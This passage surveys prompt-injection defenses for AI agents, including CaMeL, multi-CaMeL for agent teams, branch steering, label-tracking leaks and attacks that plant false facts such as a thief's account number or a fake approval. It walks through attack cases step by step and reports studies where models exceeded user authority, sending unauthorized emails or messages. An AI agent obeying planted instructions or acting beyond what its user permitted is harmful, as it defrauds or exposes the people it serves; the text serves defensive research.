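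*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes another gap in the pattern. In their example, which Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

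*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a related leak. In its example, the quarantined model reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, then drafts a reply. The draft can quote the notes, and the assistant sends it to the attacker as planned.

### A program written before the data arrives

Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a program. This planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. If an employee asked a single CaMeL agent to pay an invoice, the planner might write this:

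```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
send_money(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The three-line program is complete before the agent opens the invoice. An interpreter, a conventional program that runs code step by step, then executes those lines in a restricted version of Python, and nothing written in the invoice can add a fourth.

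This property is called control-flow integrity, which means the sequence of tool calls follows a plan fixed by trusted input alone. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) specify that it covers which calls an agent makes, their order, and the conditions for making them. It doesn't cover the values in those calls, such as the account number in the third line.

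CaMeL protects the values with information-flow tracking. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. This label is the value's provenance. A new value inherits the labels of everything that went into it. If a higher label means less trusted, and L(x) is the label of x, then for any value z computed from x and y:

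L(z) = max(L(x), L(y))

The invoice is untrusted, so `details` is untrusted, and so is the account number.

Security tools have long tracked untrusted input through ordinary programs, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that these methods don't transfer directly to agents. A model may paraphrase, summarize or translate a text, so there is no fixed string to follow. CaMeL avoids this problem by ignoring the wording. It gives the quarantined model's output the labels of everything the model read, even if the output is one word.

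That is safe but crude. When Dongol added such labels to the assistant with the private notes, the attacker learned nothing, but the assistant could no longer send any replies because the quarantined model read the notes before writing each one.

### Policies and approvals

Before each tool call, CaMeL's interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for `send_money` could require the account number to come from the company's supplier records. In the program above, the account number comes from the invoice, so the interpreter would refuse to pay or ask the employee to approve, even if the thief's sentence were worded politely enough to get past a detector.

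An approval has to cover the exact call. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the system then permits one outgoing message of any kind. An injected instruction uses up that permission by sending private data, so the system blocks the reply that the user approved. For a payment, the employee should therefore approve a specific amount to a specific account. Willison worries that people who have to approve many actions will start approving all of them, and the CaMeL paper also acknowledges this burden.

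Because the plan exists before any tool runs, other software can check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the planner's program into a finite set of states and test it against rules such as this one:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

At every point on every path through the program, the agent may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. The company could use the restriction on recipients, but the restriction on amounts would block every payment, because the amount has to come from the invoice, which is untrusted.

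### What CaMeL costs a single agent

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original results, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. None of the injections that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used almost three times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

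Later tests confirm the security but show a higher cost:

- *CapLite* (2026) tested CaMeL on small models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but each run used 93,700 tokens, compared with 28,000 without a defense.
- *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut their success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 percent but completed only 27.5 percent of the tasks.
- Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7 percent of them with its policies switched off and 37.5 percent with them on.

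Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that planning stops from those that need labels and policies. Of 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, 97 required an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using calls already in the plan. The invoice example resembles these 47 because its plan has to include a payment.

### Three secure agents in an insecure team

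CaMeL's guarantee assumes that an agent's instructions come from a trusted user, but a subagent gets its instructions from another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the guarantee still holds when every agent in a team runs CaMeL.

The researchers tested a team of three agents: an orchestrator, an SQL agent that could query a database, and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three used GPT-5.2, with no policies. The user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants' information on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the same information to an outside address.

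1. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program that would ask the SQL agent for the records, have a quarantined model summarize them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary.
2. The SQL agent's planner wrote a one-line database query. The records, including the planted instruction, went back to the orchestrator as a stored value that neither planner saw.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model wrote the summary, and the planted instruction came through with it.
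4. The orchestrator's program joined the summary to a sentence asking for a Slack message to Julie, and sent the combined text to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent treated all of that text as its user's request and showed it to its planner, which wrote a program with two actions: the Slack message to Julie and an email to the outside address.

The first two agents wrote the same programs with or without the attack, and all three followed their plans. The failure happened in step 4, where the program built a command by joining strings, as the online shop did with its SQL query. Peters-Gill and colleagues named this failure boundary laundering, and the thief's account number reaches the payments agent in the same way.

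Running CaMeL in each agent still blocks attacks that must hijack the agent reading the hostile text. The team tested OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack in which text in public data makes an SQL agent query a private database. The attack failed in all five trials because the SQL agent had written its program before it read the data.

### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

Peters-Gill and colleagues then proved that the job-applicant case is not an isolated example. They considered teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent except the one at the top has exactly one parent. A parent calls each child as it would call a tool, and the child treats the parent as its user.

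They made two assumptions about what agents can do:

- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the first and then call the second with an input that depends on the first result. Either tool may be another agent, and both may be the same one.

The claim is that any such team with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if every agent has it individually.

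The proof starts with an agent that has the untrusted tool. The team has at least two agents, so this one must have a child or a parent. If it has a child, some instruction makes it call the tool and then give the child an instruction based on the result, so the child's plan depends on untrusted data. If it has a parent, some instruction makes the parent ask it for the tool's result and then call the agent again with an instruction based on that result, so the agent's own second plan depends on untrusted data. In both cases, trusted input alone does not determine the plan.

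The assumptions are mild, since an orchestrator would have little value if it couldn't use one agent's answer in its request to another. The conclusion is fairly weak. It establishes that some instruction exposes the team, but not that most do or that an attacker could use that influence to cause harm. It also applies only when agents pass results along inside their instructions, which the researchers' own system forbids.

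### A message and a set of variables

That system, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two parts. In the job-applicant case, the orchestrator's call would change from the first of these forms to the second:

```
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)

notification_agent(
    message="Send the text in 'summary' to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
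```

The notification agent's planner reads the message and the names of the variables. It writes a program that fetches the summary with the `get_variable` tool and passes it to Slack. The planted instruction is still in the summary, so Julie may receive some odd text, but the planner never reads the summary, so the instruction can't prompt it to add an email.

Telling the orchestrator to use the second form wouldn't be enough, because its planner could make a mistake. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore changed the interpreter to enforce two rules:

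- The message must not depend on the output of any tool.
- Values in the variables keep their labels when they move to another agent.

The first rule restores control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, and so does every message in that plan. Each child's plan therefore depends only on trusted information too, and the same is true at every level of the tree. Replacing each call with the child's own program would produce one large program for the whole team, determined by trusted input. The second rule lets one agent's policy take into account where another agent found a value.

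Another agent's answer counts as tool output, so the orchestrator's planner can't read it. A warning from the reader agent about a new account number would have an effect only if the planner had already written a branch for suspicious invoices.

### How far the likeness to a parameterized query goes

A multi-CaMeL call closely resembles a parameterized query. The message corresponds to the query with its placeholders, and the variables correspond to the bound values. The planner turns the message into a program before anything reads the variables, just as a database server parses the query before it receives the values.

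Multi-CaMeL is stricter than SQL in that its interpreter is supposed to reject a message built by joining strings, whereas a database will run a query that a careless developer built that way. This should also prevent second-order injection, because text that an agent saves and later reads back counts as tool output again.

The analogy with bound values in a database query fails when a model has to read the value. A database compares a bound value with the contents of a column without interpreting it. A multi-CaMeL agent often needs a quarantined model to summarize a variable or extract something from it, and that model can follow instructions in the text. Its answer may then be false, but the program will still use it. A value can also determine which branch of the agent's program runs, whereas a bound value can't change the structure of a query.

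The instructions also differ from SQL in that they have no fixed grammar. The planner has to translate an English message into code, and it can misinterpret even an honest one.

### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To measure the effect on security, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into a benchmark for teams, MultiAgentDojo. They kept its 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals but divided the tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. The banking tools, for example, went to separate agents for transactions, files and account settings. Each model faced 949 attack cases in each setting. These are the shares that succeeded:

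| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The drop from 0.2 percent to zero reflects about nine successful attacks, all against two older models and all cases of boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites, and a hostile page contained an instruction to send someone else a link. The orchestrator pasted the page into its request to the Slack agent, which sent the link.

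GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defense, so the benchmark may be too weak to separate good defenses from bad ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Dziemian and colleagues found successful attacks against every model in their competition. The benchmark's attacks come from AgentDojo, which predates multi-CaMeL, and nobody revised them to work after passing through several agents. The 0.2 percent figure probably understates how often a determined attacker could succeed against a team that runs CaMeL only in the individual agents.

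Trusting Multi-CaMeL's zero percent attack success rate depends less on the benchmark, since rewording an attack can't move a value from the variables into the message. An adaptive attacker would look for errors in the interpreter or useful branches in the plan. Narisetty and colleagues complain that researchers have rarely tested defenses of this kind against such attackers. They ran a small test on another of these defenses, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and an adaptive one 2.6 percent, though the test used a weak model and a single attack template.

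### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness mainly on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four subagents answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. They left out 29 of its 141 tasks because the necessary data didn't exist. These are the shares of the remaining 112 that each model completed:

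| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Using CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered scores by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

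On MultiAgentDojo's harmless tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowers scores by 23.5 points, and multi-CaMeL lowers them by another 8.7, based on a plain average of the published figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 76.3 percent to 42.3 with CaMeL in each agent and to 26.8 with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss modest and note that the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap for every model. "Modest" slightly understates the loss, since GPT-4.1 scored 16 points lower with multi-CaMeL, a gap that would arise by chance less than twice in 100 comparisons.

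The trend with stronger models is more encouraging. Fable 5 refused many of the harmless tasks on MultiAgentDojo, possibly because it recognized a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1 percent without protection and 84.4 percent with either version of it. Planners that write better programs should lose fewer tasks to the protection, and the models have improved quickly.

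### Plans made without seeing the data

Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to write its plan before any tool had returned a result. It even needs the format of each result in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output to both benchmarks. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that the task needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if the original plan provided for it.

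Some failures were harder to notice. On AssetOpsBench, a subagent that had no data for the requested dates or machine sometimes returned data for similar dates or a similar machine. The orchestrator's program was already running and used the data as if it were what had been requested.

AgentDojo misses much of this problem, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 longer tasks that all require this. Each includes at least one helpful instruction in outside text, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent. Such instructions are meant to change what the agent does next, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

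An agent can also plan one step at a time while its software hides untrusted results from the planner, as in FIDES, the system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Foerster and colleagues observe that both designs still work poorly when the untrusted data specifies what to do.

### Choosing among the planned branches

A planner can prepare for surprises by writing more branches, but each branch gives an attacker another option. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false data sends the program down a path that the planner wrote for a different situation.

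One study looked at agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo, because the planner had to anticipate many possible screens. Nearly every plan for a web task needs a step that closes cookie notices. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it and land on the attacker's site. This attack doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the plan already included the click.

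In an extreme case, the plan permits any tool call. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a banking task in which the user asked it to read a file and follow the instructions there. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file could select any of them. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies turned off. Under the team's definition of control-flow integrity, the program would count as secure, even though whoever wrote the file controlled the agent.

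One remedy is to fix in advance which web requests and tool calls each branch can make, as COBRA does (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026). The branch for cookie notices, for instance, would not need to contact a new site. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks.

### Gaps in the tracking

Labels can also miss information revealed by a program's choice of branch instead of by a value. Dongol gives the example of a program that sends the attacker a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. The policy allows both numbers because they are harmless constants, but the attacker learns which branch ran. If the choice of branch depended on the user's notes, the attacker has also learned something about the notes.

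CaMeL has a strict mode, meant to close this gap, that labels whatever happens inside a branch according to the condition that led there. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter still misses some cases. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if a secret condition holds. When the condition doesn't hold, the interpreter skips that line and never relabels the variable. The variable is still "yes" and still labeled public, although its value now reveals that the condition doesn't hold.

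Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits this flaw. An untrusted value could therefore influence a message without the interpreter detecting it. CaMeL also restarts failed programs outside the tracked part of the system, which can leak one bit with each attempt. Multi-CaMeL avoids this second problem because it doesn't retry.

Garby and colleagues mention a third flaw only in a footnote, but it may matter more than the other two for teams of agents. In CaMeL's interpreter, inserting an untrusted value into quoted text could make the result count as trusted. Orchestrators write messages this way, as in the job-applicant case. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't discuss the flaw, so anyone who deploys multi-CaMeL should check whether its interpreter has it too.

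Such mistakes are easy to make in a hand-written interpreter. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language, LLMbda, and proved in the proof checker Lean that its labeling has no such gaps. Their guarantee, called noninterference, is roughly that changing data an observer isn't allowed to learn about can't change what the observer sees, except by preventing the program from finishing. This rules out some of the branch steering that control-flow integrity permits.

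### Teams that aren't trees

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove their result only for trees, where every message between agents is a call or a reply. They expect it to extend to teams in which an agent has several parents, provided the agent doesn't carry earlier conversations over from one parent to the next.

In many real systems, agents don't communicate through calls that can be split into a message and variables. In a group chat, every agent reads the whole conversation. The simulated robots that Nagaraja and colleagues tested influenced one another through a shared memory. Google's triage agent reached the privileged agent through a comment, so multi-CaMeL could have helped there only if Google had replaced the comment with such a call.

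Agents from different companies raise a further problem because neither company controls the other's interpreter. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) proposes signing the provenance of each value, so that an agent passing on untrusted data can't relabel it as trusted and the receiving company can verify the label. This is more useful than signing only the message, but the labels cover only text that stays within the monitored system. If an agent paraphrases an instruction and sends it by another route, the record of its provenance is lost.

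### A false value in a valid plan

Suppose the company runs its three payment agents on multi-CaMeL. The orchestrator's message asks the payments agent to pay the supplier, and the variables hold the amount and the account number from the invoice. No planner reads the thief's sentence. The payments agent writes a correct program and fetches the variables, but it still sends the money to the thief because the account number on the invoice is the thief's.

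Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, and in that configuration nothing would stop the payment. A policy would stop it by requiring the account number to come from the supplier records. The payments agent's interpreter could enforce this because the account number keeps its label as it moves between agents, and the label identifies an invoice as the source. Someone at the company has to write that policy, keep it up to date, and decide how to handle new suppliers.

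The policy also has to allow for users who want a document's contents to determine what the agent does. Garby and colleagues handle this with endorsement, a statement in the planner's program that a particular untrusted value may be used for a trusted purpose. The planner must write any endorsements before outside data arrives, so an attacker can't ask for one. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on.

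Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on that agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with details of a different payment. An attack of the same kind also succeeded in the original test of CaMeL. Without endorsement, the labels would have blocked both the attack and the payment that the user wanted.

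## Messages that mislead without giving an order

An assistant that handles a company's expenses might receive an email that asks for a travel refund and falsely states that the department head has approved it. The assistant may then pay out money nobody authorized, even though the email contains no hidden command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue that separating instructions from data misses a growing share of attacks. A sanitizer that removed every instruction from the email would leave the false statement in place. A system that disregarded all outside statements would be safe, but it would also disregard genuine approvals.

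The thief's account number in the invoice example also does its damage as a fact.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate, so a medical record may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. Five parameters describe each flow: the sender, the receiver, the subject, the information type and the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow.

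They extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. This is how the five parameters apply to the invoice:

| Parameter | Question about the action | What the invoice suggests | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier | A thief using the supplier's mailbox |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The supplier, at a new bank | The thief |
| Subject | Whose interests are at stake? | The company's and the supplier's | The same |
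| Information type | What is the action? | A routine payment | A payment to a stranger |
| Transmission principle | What authorizes it? | The employee's request to pay this week's invoices | The request covered paying the supplier, not changing its account |

Boundary laundering changes two of these entries, the sender and the authorization. The payments agent sees that the orchestrator sent the message and has the right to give orders, and both are true.

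An attacker can also influence the agent's judgment of whether an action is right without changing the action's parameters, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless someone replies today. The language converter that Abdelnabi and colleagues built would remove that kind of pressure, but it would pass on a false value that fits a permitted field.

### Two emails that differ in one clause

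To test existing defenses, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that someone had already authorized the recipient's assistant to reply. In the other, it made no such claim, though it might mention that an automated reply would be fine.

They first gave the emails to two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random email it should flag than to a random email it should not. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The original Prompt Guard had 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

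A detector trained on such clauses would probably do better, because the two versions differ in wording. But it would also flag true claims of authorization, because the email alone doesn't show what the user has permitted.

The second test gave each email to an assistant that could send replies. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have sent anything. These are the shares of cases in which it did:

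| Model | Neutral email | Email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

Meta SecAlign is the same Llama model with extra training to resist injection, yet it sent far more unauthorized replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the model learned to resist the typical form of an injection, or that the training conflicted with setup text that let the assistant act when appropriate. They did not test either explanation.

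The false claim added only about four percentage points for Llama and three for Meta SecAlign. Most of the failures happened without any claim of authority, so the experiment is better evidence that these models misjudge the limits of a user's request than that false claims mislead them. It also shows that training a model to ignore planted commands doesn't teach it those limits.

### An attacker that revises its story

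Newer models did much better on the original emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorized reply in only one of 150 sampled scenarios (0.67 percent). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the same model act as an attacker and rewrite the emails, with three separate runs per scenario and up to 15 attempts per run. The attacker could read the assistant's setup text and received feedback after every attempt. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of the scenarios.

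In the successful attacks, the assistant typically treated an outsider's words as permission from its own user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates of 63.3 percent for GPT-5.4, 89.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 92.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

A second version of the attack was supposed to argue only from what the user would want, without inventing permission. It succeeded 79 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 but rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker often invented permission anyway, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that result as exploratory.

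Two features of the main test made the assistant easier to fool. The assistant's setup text told it to send emails without asking the user whenever it judged that appropriate. It also had no way to check whether the user had given the permission. A real email assistant could search the user's sent mail, which an outsider can't normally alter.

### Permission that spreads to another request

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained two requests. The user had authorized the assistant to handle the first, such as updating an internal tracker, but not the second, which was to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorized request in 65 percent of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent.

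When the user added that all external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 12 percent for GPT-5.2. The doctored invoice also combines an authorized request with an unauthorized one, so a sentence from the employee about changed accounts might help a good deal. Still, 12 percent is a high failure rate for payments.

Seeing legitimate requests first also helped. In another test, assistants saw up to ten of them before one that went beyond their permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0 percent of the excessive requests, compared with 29.9 percent without that history. The improvement was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, which still carried out about a quarter of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could shape what the agent later treats as normal.

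### False details about who wrote a message

Sometimes the system already has the correct information and the model misreads it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case in which someone took over an agent's identity by changing a display name. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the problem systematically in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In their attacks, an outsider's text caused a model to misread facts its own tools had recorded, such as who wrote a comment. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, mistook an outsider's comment for a maintainer's.

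Escaping special characters did not prevent this, because a language model has no exact rule for where one field ends and the next begins. Choi and colleagues also tried a sanitizer that stripped these characters from untrusted fields. On JSON data, it cut the attacks' success rate from 31–43 percent to 3 percent or less. But the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent, because web links and file paths need the same characters.

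They then ran 108 of these attacks on a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo with various defenses:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks. Without its policies, CaMeL still let a quarter of them succeed because its quarantined model extracted the wrong values.

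An outsider's comment and a maintainer's comment can look alike to the model, but the software that fetched them has each author's name in a separate field. Ordinary code can check that name against a list of maintainers before the agent acts, so the agent doesn't have to infer the author from the text.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can assert whatever fact would make an action appropriate, and an agent that can't check such assertions has to accept some false ones or reject some true ones.

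An appendix turns part of this into a theorem. Imagine two situations in which a payments agent receives exactly the same information. In one, the supplier has really changed banks. In the other, a thief has written the message. Let p be the probability that the agent pays into the new account after seeing that information. Since the information is the same, p is the same in both situations:

- If the message is false, the agent pays the thief with probability p.
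- If the message is true, the agent fails to pay the supplier with probability 1 − p.

The two error rates add up to 100 percent, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. A more intelligent model can't lower the total, because there is no difference to detect.

The proof is correct but narrow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in any particular system. It also no longer applies to a pair once the agent can check something that differs between the two situations. They claim more broadly that attackers can invent endless stories and that each verification method covers only some of them.

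A designer needs to verify only the facts on which an action depends, not every story that might be used to justify it. A thief might explain a new bank account with a merger, an audit or a bank failure, but the company can ignore the explanation if its software checks the account number. The list of facts is short for a payments agent but very long for a general assistant that can write to anyone about anything, so this defense is much harder to apply there.

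The two errors can also have very different costs. Suppose that phoning a supplier costs the company $20 in staff time and that paying a thief costs $10,000. Calling about every change of account is then worthwhile if more than one change in 500 is fraudulent. The agent would refuse every change at first, but this would delay an honest supplier only a little.

### Signed approvals

A digital signature could solve the problem in the refund example. If the department head signs an approval for one refund, with the traveler's name and the amount, the assistant's software can verify it. Unlike a signature on a message between agents, this signature comes from the person with the authority to approve the refund and covers that exact action.

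The drawback is that an approval given in a hallway or an ordinary email no longer counts. The head also has to sign each request, and can still sign one because of false information.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases made by agents, has this last problem. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) explains that the user approves and signs three documents, called mandates, for the intended purchase, the cart contents, and the payment. The signatures do not show that the information behind the mandates was true. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports several attacks that misled the agent before it produced a mandate, so every signature was valid.

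*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible". The protocol instead relies on constraints inside the mandates to limit the damage. One of its sample agents sets a list of allowed payees and a range of amounts. Another, meant for purchases where the user is present, sets no constraints, so a developer who copies it will not have any either.

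*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes combining approvals with a lookup. Before each transaction, software would check the agent's authority in the organization's current records, along with limits on each payment and on the total, and then issue a single-use credential. An approval would stop working when the organization withdrew it.

### Trusted records and independent sources

The company in the invoice example already has a record of its suppliers' accounts. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains when an agent needs such a record and when it can rely on agreement among documents.

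Suppose an attacker controls at most k sources. Pandey and colleagues prove that software can safely act only if exactly one action is consistent with the evidence, given that up to k sources may be lying. If two actions are possible, the software has to stop. The reasoning resembles that of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, but it also identifies the cases where acting is safe. When N independent sources all report the same value, the condition is:

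N > 2k

An agent needs three independent sources to withstand one dishonest source. If it has only two, it can notice a disagreement and stop, but it can't tell which source is right. If it has only one, as when an account number appears only on an invoice, it needs a trusted record to check the source against.

Matching messages don't confirm a claim if they all trace back to one source. In the invoice system, the invoice, the reader agent's summary and the orchestrator's order all give the same account number, but the summary and the order repeat what the invoice said, so a thief had to alter only the invoice to make all three match.

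Independent sources are scarce. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organizations on sanctions lists and found that only about 15 percent had three or more separate authorities behind the listing, while about three-quarters had just one. They also checked 450 software packages. Sixteen percent seemed to have three independent confirmations of where their code came from, but two of the three always depended on GitHub.

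One test gave agents five documents per payment, one of them a false document from an attacker. When agents read all five together, four of the five models made the wrong payment in 72 to 100 percent of attacks. When software compared values from separate readings of the documents, it made no wrong payments and stopped at most about 4 percent of honest ones. However, having five independent documents favors this defense, and nobody optimized the attacks against the live models.

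Some requests have no record to consult. An agent asked to pay the latest electricity bill, for example, has to learn the amount and account from the bill. For such tasks, *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces each proposed action back to the passages that led to it, sets aside any passages that look out of place, and checks whether the rest still support the action and fit the user's request. In attacks on 320 test cases, including misleading handoffs between agents, this reduced the success rate from 28.8 percent to 3.8 percent, and the agent completed 87.5 percent of ordinary tasks.

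This is a good result for work that strict isolation would prevent. But the method still depends on judging which passages look out of place, and a false account number may look normal if it is the only one on the bill.

### Asking a person

Many systems leave difficult cases to the user. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested how well this works in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). They had 80 volunteers each review 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the full invoice data.

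| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

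More information clearly helped. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests got through. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they see far fewer unsafe requests and have less reason to stay alert.

People also don't always use the control they have. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants personally approved 133.

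In practice, some users stop reviewing what agents ask to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

The theorem about identical information applies to people too. An employee who sees only the agent's summary of the invoice can't tell a real change of account from a fraudulent one any better than the agent can. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, the coding agents asked for approval but justified the action with the same false information that had misled them. A call to a number in the company's records works better because it gives the employee information the thief doesn't control.

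### The case for blocking orders anyway

Separating data from instructions is still useful. When Choi and colleagues ran 935 conventional injections on the same agent, at most 0.7 percent succeeded under any defense, and only 0.2 percent with no added defense. Those attacks were not adaptive, so the true risk is higher. Still, it is harder for an attacker to invent a believable fact for each task than to reuse a command.

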